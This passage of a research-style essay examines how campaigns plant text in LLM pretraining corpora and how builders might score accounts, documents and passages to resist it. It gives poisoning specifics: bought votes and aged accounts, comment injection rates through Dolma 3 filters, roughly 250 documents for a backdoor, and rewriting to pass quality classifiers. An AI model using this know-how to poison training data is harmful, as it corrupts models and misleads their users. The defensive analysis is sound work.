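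That short-lived benefit could still influence a corpus, because a builder who selects projects by their stars sees only the total on the day of collection. The builder could instead count only stars from accounts that have done other work on GitHub, or wait several months and leave out projects that GitHub has since removed. The delay matters little, because builders often use data that is years old.

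Reddit votes are for sale too. Novaknown cites a seller that charges $0.02 per upvote, and estimates that about 40 cents of upvotes would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The seller's price is only an advertised one and the estimate comes from a little-known site, so the true cost could be several times higher. Even at ten times the estimate, or $4 per post, a campaign could promote 250 posts for $1,000.

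A long and varied history doesn't prove much either. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives, looking for accounts that mentioned brands unusually often. The top 5% of accounts by this measure wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads asking what to buy, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, they wrote 31%, compared with an expected 8%.

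Vijeh then looked at those accounts' full histories. They were 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 subreddits, the same as a comparison group. Some of the accounts may belong to marketers, but others probably belong to people who just love a particular knife. A score based on age and breadth of interests would have been the same for both kinds of account.

The best-known case of patiently earned trust involves XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools found in most versions of Linux. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to the project. The next year, several accounts with almost no history pressed its overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over more responsibility. Jia Tan gained permission to change the code directly and published an official release in March 2023.

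In February 2024, about two years and four months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor on March 29.

The Jia Tan case is a good test of account scores, although it concerned software rather than training data. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. In early 2024 the account had years of useful work behind it and the trust of Collin, a respected maintainer, so any score based on its history would have been high. The accounts that pressed Collin would have scored badly, but they only needed to persuade him.

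Few campaigns would put in this much effort. Access to many of the world's servers could justify two years of work, but a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its peptides has easier options. A government that wanted to influence how future models describe a war might have the patience and staff to do it.

### Reddit's countermeasures

Reddit has a financial incentive to remove planted posts because its human conversations help it sell advertising and data. According to Bloomberg, it was using AI against stealth marketing by July 2026, though it still relies heavily on users to remove rule-breaking content. Vivek (2026), in *Reddit's AI is hunting brands*, reports that the tools include large language models that look for conversations planted by brands and marketers.

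MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) summarises Reddit's results, including a 20% reduction in users' exposure to spam and the removal of nearly two million fake votes a day. These numbers are hard to apply to a corpus. Exposure depends on how many people see a post, so Reddit could reduce it by 20% just by catching popular spam sooner. A planted comment that nobody reads adds almost nothing to exposure but can still end up in a corpus. The vote figure excludes fake votes that Reddit missed.

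Reddit also announced in March 2026 that it would ask some accounts to prove that a human runs them. According to Novaknown, it does so only when it already suspects that an account is a bot. This protects the privacy of most users, but a person who writes promotional posts by hand would pass the check, and someone who buys an aged account and posts carefully enough to avoid suspicion would never face it. A builder therefore can't assume that Reddit has verified an account just because it hasn't banned it.

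These measures help a builder who collects the text late. Reddit's moderators and software may take weeks to find a planted post, so a feed that collects posts within seconds will include text that a later copy would not. A builder with a live feed should apply later deletions to its copy.

### Google's attempts to score authors

In August 2005 Google filed a patent application called "Agent rank" for a way to score individual authors, and the US patent office granted it in July 2009. Authors would digitally sign what they wrote, including separate contributions to the same page. An author's reputation would depend on how others responded to the signed work, and a good reputation would help the author's other work rank higher in search results, wherever it appeared.

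A digital signature would still identify a writer who moved from Substack to a private domain, and would distinguish a commenter from the article's author. It doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, because one person can create any number of signing keys. One version in the patent starts from a group of trusted authors who endorse other people's work, which is a form of seeding. The patent doesn't show that Google ever used the method.

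Google did launch a simpler programme, called Authorship, in June 2011. Writers linked their articles to their Google profiles, where they also listed the sites they wrote for. Google displayed their names and photographs beside their articles in search results. It removed the photographs in June 2014 and ended the programme that August, saying the information was less useful to searchers than it had hoped. Many writers had never added the links, and others had added them incorrectly.

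Google backed Authorship and offered writers a visible reward, but many still didn't take part. A corpus builder has less to offer, so a score that depended on voluntary signatures would leave most honest text unsigned. Campaigns would have a stronger motive to sign than ordinary writers would.

Two-way links are still useful where they exist. If a GitHub profile links to annabakes.com and the site links back, the same person probably controls both, and the builder can combine their records. A one-way link doesn't prove shared control, since anyone can link to a respected writer's page.

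### Privacy, newcomers and stolen accounts

To score accounts, a builder must collect each person's posts in one place, which that person may not have expected. Someone might discuss their job in one subreddit and an illness in another, and the combined record could identify them. Friedman and Resnick give the example of AIDS support forums, which couldn't function if members feared that people they knew would find out about their condition.

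Supporters of account scores can reply that a builder doesn't need to know anyone's real name. Ford and Strauss argue that people usually escape accountability because their online identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. A builder can replace each username with a code, calculate a few figures such as account age and number of removed posts, and delete the combined history. This reduces the risk, but anyone with access to the text could still search for a distinctive sentence online and find the username.

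Leaving the contents of posts out of the score would also help. The builder would learn little about someone's health or politics from a score based on dates and removals, and could defend it more easily than one based on the person's opinions. But such a score would miss a planted account with a normal posting schedule and no removals.

The harm to newcomers is harder to avoid. People often open a new account to write about abuse, addiction or a dispute with an employer, and they may never use it again. A corpus builder can't tell these accounts from burners. Filtering them out would remove some of the corpus's most candid first-hand writing, on subjects where such writing is rare.

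A builder can reduce this loss by treating a new account as unknown instead of bad, and by using other evidence when an account has few posts. An account that was new in 2025 may have two years of history by the time somebody builds a corpus in 2027, and the builder can then restore its early posts. There will never be more evidence about people who posted once and left, so screening out burner accounts will also exclude some honest posts.

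Stolen accounts create the opposite problem, because a campaign takes over a record that an honest person built. A builder can look for a long gap followed by a change in language, topics or posting hours, and score the two periods separately, as with a subreddit that changes hands. Honest people also take breaks and find new interests, so such a change doesn't justify a penalty.

### What a campaign would do instead

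Suppose a builder trusts an account only after it has existed for a year and published 20 ordinary posts. None of the 250 burners in the earlier example would qualify. To get all of them accepted, the campaign would have to publish 5,000 ordinary posts and wait a year. Secondary Infektion's operators, who usually abandoned an account within an hour, would have had to change their methods.

A prolific new account would fail too, at least at first. Its owner could keep it going for a year and then plant text, but would have to start again if the builder or the platform noticed. The same rule applies to text planted in comments on other people's pages only if the builder has kept the username with each comment.

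The campaign with five aged accounts would meet the requirements on its first day. At $40 per account, it would pay $200 to plant 250 documents, or 80 cents each. If the platform or the builder caught each account after five planted posts and kept its later posts out of the corpus, the campaign would need 50 accounts, costing $2,000. If they caught each account after one post, it would need 250 accounts, costing $10,000.

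Account scores therefore penalize throwaway accounts most and favor anyone with the patience to build up accounts or the money to buy them. A dataset builder can do little about the price of an aged account, but can limit how much planted text each one contributes before it loses its good score.

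## Scoring documents and the passages inside them

A campaign that buys aged accounts also gets their good reputation scores. A dataset builder can avoid this problem by judging each document on its text alone, as quality classifiers do. An unknown writer's first post can then score as well as a respected author's hundredth, but a planted post can also score well if its author writes in the right style.

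### What earns a high score

Builders train a quality classifier on examples of text they want and text they don't. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the examples used to train DCLM-fastText, the classifier for the DCLM corpus. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The builders chose the Reddit answers with the most karma, so Reddit's voters partly decided what kind of writing this classifier scores highly. The bad examples were random web pages.

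The FineWeb-Edu classifier, from Hugging Face, scores web pages for educational value. Its builders used a large language model to rate pages from 0 to 5, then trained a model with 110 million parameters to predict those ratings.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how these two classifiers change the mix of text in a corpus. They sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats, then used each classifier separately to select the roughly 30 billion tokens it scored highest. The table gives the shares of six formats before and after selection.

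| Format | Whole corpus | FineWeb-Edu selection | DCLM-fastText selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

When each classifier selected about 15% of the corpus, FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 8% of the text in comment sections and DCLM-fastText kept 22%. A builder who switches from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-fastText nearly triples the comment text in the corpus, both honest and planted, without making any decision about trust.

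DCLM-fastText gives especially high scores to questions with answers. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French language models, reports a test that mixed questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, into ordinary web documents. The classifier ranked every one of the questions in the top 5%. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples gave scores near zero to many well-written, informative texts, perhaps because it had learned to associate the format of news articles with the bad examples.

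These classifiers still improve the models trained on the text they select. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefit to removing bad text, and finds that the text a classifier keeps doesn't necessarily resemble the good examples. A classifier therefore helps against garbled pages and crude spam, but much less against a planted article by a competent writer or a language model.

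### Why fluent false text passes

A classifier that scores style or educational value doesn't check facts. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested this on a reconstruction of the quality filter for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which favoured text resembling books, Wikipedia and a collection of selected web pages. The researchers scored 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference in their scores. Newer classifiers are trained on other examples, but none of those described here was trained on accuracy labels.

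The same filter also penalised some honest writing. In opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five percentage points, while doubling the length raised it by about nine. Rural schools scored lower than urban ones even after the researchers accounted for home values and parents' education. Each effect was fairly small, but a filter of this kind would remove more of the short first-person posts that are common on Reddit and personal blogs.

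A campaign can also change its style to get a better score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents to look like Wikipedia articles while keeping the same information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose more. Rewriting moved between 5% and just over 7% of documents from a score of 2 or lower to a passing score of 3 or higher. These were random web pages, many with little to teach. A campaign could write an educational-looking article from the start, score several drafts and publish the highest-scoring one.

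Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the language model that supplied the original ratings. When they asked people to rate 100 documents by the same instructions, the scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The typical error is probably smaller, because these were the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

All three classifiers also have an input limit of 512 tokens, or about 380 English words. Unless the builder splits up a long document, text after that point doesn't affect its score. Comments usually come at the end of a page, so a planted comment below a long article may enter the corpus unscored.

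### How often a planted comment would survive

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a planted comment is to reach a training corpus. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it is still there after crawling and text extraction. The last term is the chance that the page then passes the builder's filters.

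The researchers used pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and the published software for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words.

| Stage | What has to happen | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The page has comments (from a scan of 181,857 pages) | 3.4% |
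| Extraction | The planted comment remains in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| Basic filters | The page passes checks on its address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filters | The page passes as English | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | The page scores above the threshold for its topic | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages. Multiplying 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.0013, or 0.13%. Deduplication made no difference.

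The 0.13% chance is for a random page in the crawl, and most pages have no comments. For a page with comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The higher figure is more relevant to a campaign, because the people running it would look for pages where they can comment.

Suppose the campaign wants 250 planted documents in the corpus, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. It would have to try about 190,000 pages if it picked them at random, but only about 6,300 if it picked pages that accept comments. One person posting a comment a minute could finish those 6,300 in 105 hours. The campaign could reduce the number further by running the public filters itself and choosing pages that pass. If every page it chose passed, only extraction would remove comments, and about 350 would be enough.

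The filters did little to distinguish planted comments from ordinary ones. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their original comments and 5.5% passed with planted ones, a difference they don't consider significant. More than 92% of pages failed even with their original comments, so most of the planted text was discarded because of the pages it appeared on.

In another test, a language model rewrote planted comments over several rounds, using feedback about which ones had survived, but this didn't significantly raise the survival rate either. Some very implausible comments still passed. A page with a comment claiming that there is no gravity in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

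Advertisements turned out to be a poor way to plant text. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages, and none contained a text advertisement. Most advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't do. Even when the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a browser, they found no advertiser's text that a crawler could have extracted.

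### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate of 3.4% includes every page with comments, even those where a stranger can't post. In a separate count of comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. That count covers more pages than the main scan, so the two don't match exactly. If the 23% applies to the main scan, the overall chance falls from 0.13% to about 0.03%. A campaign could create accounts on many of the other sites, but that would take more work.

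Some of the open forms would also reject a planted comment. The researchers posted successfully to their own copies of WordPress, the blogging software on 85% of the pages with comments, but those copies had default settings that allowed anonymous comments. A real site might have a spam filter or an owner who deletes advertisements. The crawler must also return after the comment appears and before anyone removes it, and HALFLIFE doesn't include a probability for that.

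The filtering results come from a single pipeline. DCLM-fastText would probably keep more comment pages, and FineWeb-Edu fewer. The English filter alone removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, so the results provide little evidence about corpora in other languages. Graf and colleagues suspect that campaigns could more easily fill a corpus in a language with little text online.

When builders also rewrite web pages with a language model, the rewriting removes some kinds of planted text much more often than others. Graf and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages. Garbled text meant to cause a backdoor survived in only 1.2%, and the trigger for another kind of backdoor survived in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore protects quite well against strange trigger phrases, but it can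 leave a clumsily worded false claim in place and improve its wording.

### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text to see whether it changed them. The text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing.

They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text from Dolma 3. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then instruction-tuned each model, training it further on requests and good responses that contained no planted text.

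The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the campaign's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text preferred the campaign's company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
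|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, planted text changed the models' preferences at every size. The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the corpus. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the smallest model, with 0.01% planted text, and the 709-million-parameter model, with 0.001%, both trained on somewhat under 300,000 planted tokens. Their preferences moved by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points.

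Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions per pair, a remaining difference of one to three points could easily be noise. The results in the table are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a builder could easily filter out. When the researchers removed all the speaker labels, the untuned models shifted by about as much, but the largest model had no shift left after tuning.

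This is weak evidence that planted comments would bias a finished chatbot. Commercial models are much larger and go through much more post-training, and the test measured probabilities rather than what a model would tell someone choosing a car. A campaign would also need some 10,000 comments of about 50 tokens each to reach even the lowest rate in the largest model. At a 4% survival rate, it would have to post around 260,000 to get that many into the corpus.

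### Separating comments from the page

A document score is of little use against planted comments because a page may have many authors. A 37-word planted comment makes up less than 4% of a 1,000-word article, so rejecting the page would discard far more legitimate text than planted text.

Graf and colleagues suggest comment-aware extraction, in which the software treats comments differently from the main text, but they haven't tested it. It would have to run while the page's markup is still available. Most pages with comments use WordPress, so a few rules for its standard layouts would cover a large share of them. The software could then delete the comments or store each one as a separate passage with its username and date.

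Comments are much harder to find after extraction. Wettig and colleagues originally wanted separate categories for comment sections and discussion forums, but merged them because language models often had trouble distinguishing the two from a page's text and address alone.

That distinction matters because deleting comments does more damage on some sites than on others. Most newspaper articles are complete without their comments. But if a Reddit thread has one question and 200 replies, deleting the replies leaves only the question. On a programming forum, the builder would keep people's problems and delete the solutions. On r/ExplainLikeImFive, the rule would delete the answers that DCLM-fastText's builders used as examples of good text.

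A builder could therefore delete comments from news sites and ordinary blogs while keeping those on forums. This would stop campaigns that post under other people's articles, but not planted replies on Reddit. The builder needs to score each passage separately to deal with those.

Running an ordinary quality classifier on each comment isn't a good solution, because comments are short and GPT-3's filter gave shorter texts lower scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* also found a length-related bias in the classifiers it examined. A threshold meant for whole pages could remove a helpful two-sentence reply while keeping a long, polished advertisement. The builder would need a classifier trained on comments, and could add evidence from the account's history or the subreddit.

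Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls. If a comment appears in the December copy but not the October one, the builder can treat it as riskier than the older text around it. This can catch comments that a campaign adds long after a page is published. It doesn't help with a new page, where all the comments are new, or with a page that the crawler captured only once.

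The builder could require a comment to appear in two crawls some months apart, which would give moderators time to delete planted text. The newest honest comments would then have to wait for the next corpus. Deduplication can interfere, because a pipeline that keeps only the latest copy of each page, as Olmo 3's did, discards the older copy needed for the comparison. On an abandoned blog, a planted comment will pass the test because nobody is there to delete it.

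### Trust for each word: WikiTrust

Wikipedia saves every version of every article. A system called WikiTrust used this history to give each word its own trust score.

It started by scoring authors. Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, proposed that editors should gain reputation when later editors keep their changes and lose it when later editors undo them. Let d(x, y) be the amount of editing it takes to turn version x into version y. If an editor changes version 0 into version 1, and someone else later produces version 2, the score for the first edit is:

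[d(0, 2) − d(1, 2)] / d(0, 1)

If the first editor adds ten words and the second editor keeps them all, the score is (10 − 0) / 10 = 1. If the second editor deletes them all, the score is (0 − 10) / 10 = −1. The effect on the first editor's reputation also depends on the size of the edit and the second editor's reputation. The system gives separate credit for new text that survives.

In Adler and de Alfaro's test on the French Wikipedia, later editors quickly undid 5.7% of all edits by registered users, but 23.9% of edits by users with low reputations. Most edits by low-reputation users were still not undone quickly. Many of these users were just new. The system had to start newcomers as low as proven offenders, because offenders could otherwise escape a low reputation by registering again.

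Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues (2008), in *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content*, extended the scores from authors to words. A new word starts with a fraction of its author's reputation. Each time another editor saves the article without changing the word, if that editor's reputation r is higher than the word's trust t, the trust rises to t + c(r − t), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

If reputations run from 0 to 10 and c is 0.2, a sentence added by a burner account with no reputation starts with a trust of 0. When an editor with a reputation of 9 edits the article and leaves the sentence unchanged, its trust rises to 1.8. When another editor with a reputation of 8 does the same, it rises to about 3. The sentence needs several more edits like these to gain high trust, and burner accounts can't provide them, however many there are.

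The full system has further protections:

- It remembers deleted text, so a vandal can't reset an article's trust by erasing it and letting someone restore it.
- It lowers trust at the edges of a deletion or a moved block, because the change may have altered the meaning of the text around it.
- It keeps a list of the last few editors who raised each word's trust, and doesn't let them raise it again until others have done so.

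The last rule also limits fake accounts, which can raise a word's trust only if their reputations exceed its current trust. *Robust content-driven reputation* (2008) adds a method that prevents a group of fake accounts from raising the highest reputation among them without doing useful work, though a campaign could still do that work to gain reputation.

Adler and colleagues tested the word scores on 1,000 English Wikipedia articles with at least 200 versions each. Words in the bottom half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of the text that editors deleted. A word in that half had a 33% chance of disappearing in the next version, compared with 1.9% for all words.

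These figures show that the scores predict whether text will last, which isn't the same as whether it is true. Adler and colleagues chose this test partly because they considered truth poorly defined and expensive to assess. A false statement can last for years if nobody who works on the article knows enough to question it. The editor who wrote the fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia could have built an excellent reputation under this system, and editors who corrected the formatting would have raised the false text's trust score.

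A corpus builder could still use word scores to choose which version of a Wikipedia article to include. If the latest version contains a new paragraph with low trust scores, the builder can take an earlier version or leave out the paragraph. *TokTrack* (2017), a dataset covering the English edition, already records where each word originated and how long it survived, so the builder doesn't have to compare all the versions again.

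The method can't work on an ordinary crawled page, because a single copy doesn't show who wrote each word or who later had the chance to remove it. Of the five platforms in this comparison, only GitHub offers a similar public record, and many of its repositories have just one contributor. On Reddit, people can't edit each other's comments, so the fact that a comment has been up for three years doesn't show whether knowledgeable readers approved of it or whether anyone read it.

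## Combining levels when an author has few documents

A builder who can't trace each word's history the way WikiTrust does can still judge authors by their past documents. But many people on Reddit, Medium and the blog hosts have posted very little, which makes these judgments unreliable. Suppose 80% of an author's documents are good. A builder who checked 10,000 of them would almost certainly measure a share between 79% and 81%. If the author had only ten documents, all ten would be good about 11% of the time. With one document, the measured share could only be 0% or 100%.

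A platform has plenty of documents to measure, but its average does not describe any particular author. *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (2020), a paper on collecting facts about obscure subjects, describes the same shortage of evidence about individual sources across the web. Anyone can publish, so many sources make only a few claims about one or two subjects, and a bad estimate of their reliability makes it harder to tell which claims are true.

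The usual solution is back-off, which means using a larger unit's score when a smaller unit has too little data for its own. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues tried this on more than two billion web pages at Google in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015).

### Scoring a source by its facts

The method judges a source by whether its facts are correct, not by its links or style. Software first extracted 2.8 billion statements from web pages as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A source's accuracy is the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct.

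Estimates of which sources are reliable and which triples are true depend on each other. Dong and colleagues began by giving every source an accuracy of 0.8. They used those accuracies to estimate the probability that each triple was true, then reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of its triples. They repeated these two steps several times.

In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya. If each page has accuracy A and there are n possible false answers, each page's vote counts for ln(nA / (1 − A)). With A at 0.6 and n at 10, each vote counts for 2.7, so USA gets 10.8 and Kenya 5.4. This gives USA a probability of 99.5%.

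The full model also estimates whether the software misread the page, so that a source doesn't lose trust for the software's mistake. This matters because Dong's slides, *Knowledge Fusion and Knowledge-Based Trust*, report a check of 25 false triples in which only one came from an error on the page itself.

The votes are counted as if sources were independent, so a campaign can sway the result by publishing more pages. If someone published three more pages giving Kenya, the same calculation would put Kenya at about 94%. The next round would then raise the estimated accuracy of the pages that gave Kenya and lower that of the others. Dong and colleagues mention methods for detecting sources that copy each other, but describe scaling them to billions of sources as an open problem.

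### The SplitAndMerge algorithm

The software has to decide what counts as a source before it scores anything. Dong and colleagues used a three-level hierarchy of sources: a website, one predicate on that website (such as date of birth), and one predicate on one page of that website. They preferred the finest level, but 74% of pages had fewer than five triples, while 15 websites had more than 100 million each.

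Their SplitAndMerge algorithm adjusts the sources to fit between a minimum size m and a maximum size M:

1. Put all the sources at the finest level on a waiting list, and start an empty list of finished sources.
2. Take a source off the waiting list and count its triples.
3. If it has more than M, divide its triples at random into groups of similar size, using as few groups as the maximum allows. Add the groups to the finished list.
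4. If it has fewer than m, find its parent in the hierarchy and put the parent on the waiting list, where other small sources with the same parent join it. If the source is already a whole website, it has no parent, so add it to the finished list as it is.
5. If its size is between m and M, add it to the finished list unchanged.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the waiting list is empty.

Dong and colleagues give an example with 1,000 sources from one website, each containing one triple and each with a different predicate and page. The minimum source size is 5 triples and the maximum is 500. Every source is too small, so the algorithm replaces each with its parent, which is identified by website and predicate. No two sources share a predicate, so the parents are also too small, and the algorithm merges them all into one source for the whole website. That source has 1,000 triples, which is too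 many, so the algorithm splits it at random into two sources of 500.

The two new sources replace the original 1,000 and don't correspond to anything on the website. Dong and colleagues could accept this because they split large sources only to speed up the computation. Splitting cut the total running time by about half, and merging added 8.6% to that reduced time.

Random splitting does not separate authors. Suppose the 1,000 sources were accounts with one post each, and 20 of them belonged to a campaign. Each half would get about ten planted posts, so both would be about 2% planted, like the original. A builder who wants smaller units for judging trust has to split by username or another attribute that differs between authors.

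### What merging did on real data

Dong and colleagues compared their model with and without SplitAndMerge, checking the results against Freebase, a large database of facts. They also tried starting every source at the default accuracy and using Freebase to estimate each source's initial accuracy.

| Starting accuracy | SplitAndMerge | Error in predicting which triples are true | Triples that received a prediction |
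|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.8 | No | 0.105 | 84.9% |
| Default of 0.8 | Yes | 0.090 | 93.9% |
| Estimated from Freebase | No | 0.054 | 86.4% |
| Estimated from Freebase | Yes | 0.059 | 95.5% |

With the default start, merging lowered the error and let the model make predictions for more triples. With the Freebase start, merging also increased coverage but made the predictions slightly worse. Dong and colleagues explain that good initial estimates help most when sources are small, and merging discards some of that detail. For a corpus builder, this suggests backing off less when there is direct evidence about an account, such as a record of removed posts.

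The scores were promising where they existed. Manual checks found that 85 of 100 sampled websites with scores above 0.9 were trustworthy, and only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model found at least five triples on only 119 million of the more than two billion pages, and on 5.6 million of 26 million websites. According to Dong, 95% of the sampled high scorers held mainly semi-structured data, which would include tables and lists of attributes. A Reddit comment about a medicine would rarely yield five triples. Forum websites also often scored low. Dong and colleagues cite a Yahoo Answers page that said the Welsh actor Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand. A low score for the site would also count against everyone there who answered correctly.

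### From facts to authors

A builder can keep the hierarchy but change its levels to domain, section, account and document. An account with too few documents gets its section's score, or the domain's score if the section also has too few.

This works well on a blog host, where each blog belongs to one section and usually to one author. On Reddit, an account can post in 30 subreddits, so it doesn't belong to a single section. The builder could combine an account's posts across subreddits before backing off, which would give more data on each person. Keeping them apart would instead show when someone behaves well in one subreddit and badly in another. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that score one website separately for different kinds of facts. The builder could also score accounts by subject, since someone reliable about bread may not be reliable about vaccines, but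 that would leave even fewer documents in each part.

SplitAndMerge has an awkward cutoff when applied to accounts. With a minimum of five documents, it would pool an account that has four with other small accounts. A fifth document would give the account its own score, which could be completely different from the pool's.

### The shrinkage formula

Statisticians usually prefer a gradual version of back-off called shrinkage, which moves a small unit's score toward the average of a larger one:

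score = (good documents + k × parent mean) / (documents + k)

Here, a good document is one that passed whatever check the builder uses, such as a manual review. The parent mean is the share of good documents in the section or domain. The formula in effect gives every account k extra documents of average quality, so an account's own record outweighs the parent mean only once it has more than k documents. Jøsang and Haller use the same formula in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* to rate members of online markets.

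Suppose the parent mean is 0.8 and k is 20. An account whose only document is good scores (1 + 16) / (1 + 20), or 0.81. An account with 190 good documents out of 200 scores (190 + 16) / (200 + 20), or 0.94. The single document barely moves the first score from the parent mean, while the second score is close to the account's own record of 0.95.

A builder can estimate k from the data. It should be small if accounts differ greatly in quality and large if they are similar. A k of 20 with a mean of 0.8 fits a platform where accounts' true shares of good documents typically differ from the average by about nine percentage points.

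Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, review the evidence for shrinkage in economics, where researchers use it to compare schools, teachers and hospitals. In data on elementary schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, they estimate that shrinkage reduced the average squared error by 24%. It corrected the estimates for schools that looked unusually good or bad by chance.

Shrinkage improves the estimates on average across all the schools, but it makes the estimate worse for a school whose true value is far from the average. Hull and Kolesár derive a limit on how far a school can be from the average before this happens. A rough application to an account with one document in the example above gives a limit of 4.7 standard deviations. An account that publishes only planted text would be about nine standard deviations below the average, so shrinkage is least suited to the accounts a campaign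 creates.

### How back-off helps burner accounts

Suppose the builder admits documents from any account that scores at least 0.75. Every burner account with one good-looking post scores 0.81, so the builder admits its documents. Even if the builder checked the post and found it bad, the account would score 16 / 21, or 0.76, and the builder would admit its next post.

Changing k doesn't solve this. The score always falls between the parent mean, here 0.8, and the account's own record, so an account with a perfect record of one document can't score below 0.8. A smaller k would raise the score. With k at 2, the value Jøsang and Haller use by default, the burner would score 0.87.

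Back-off gives the parent's reputation to the accounts the builder knows least about. Honest members earned that reputation over many posts, but each new account gets it without earning it. If a campaign has 250 burner accounts, all 250 get the reputation, and a bad result for one has almost no effect on the others.

A campaign can also raise the parent's score. Suppose it creates a subreddit, publishes ten ordinary posts there and waits for the builder to approve them. Shrinking the subreddit toward a platform mean of 0.8 gives it a score of (10 + 16) / 30, or 0.87. A burner account with one good-looking post there then also scores 0.87, higher than it would in an average part of the platform.

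The formula can't correct for a weak check, either. If the builder uses a quality classifier to decide which documents are good, one new account with 250 fluent planted posts could score 266 / 270, or 0.99, which is higher than the score of the honest account with 190 good documents out of 200.

### A separate average for newcomers

Shrinkage usually relies on the assumption that the amount of data about a unit doesn't help predict its quality. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied a case where this is false, using estimates of how well children from poor families do in later life depending on the US neighbourhood where they grew up. Neighbourhoods with few such children had less precise estimates but tended to offer better prospects, and standard shrinkage pulled their estimates down toward the national average. For some measures, shrinkage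 was worse than the raw estimates at picking promising neighbourhoods.

On a platform with many burner accounts, the error would go the other way, because accounts with few documents would be worse than average and shrinkage would raise their scores too much. Chen's remedy of shrinking each unit toward the average for units with a similar amount of data applies in both cases. Hull and Kolesár describe a simple way to do this by sorting units into bins. A corpus builder could check a few hundred documents from accounts with one post, a few hundred from accounts with two to four, and so on, then use each group's average as its parent mean.

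Suppose only 30% of the documents from new accounts turn out to be good. With a newcomer mean of 0.3, the account with one good document scores (1 + 6) / 21, or 0.33, which is below the threshold of 0.75. The threshold now excludes every account with only one post, whether it is a burner or an honest newcomer's. The account with 190 good documents out of 200 still scores 0.89. If the builder kept using the newcomer mean as accounts grew, a new account would need 36 good documents in a row to reach 0.75.

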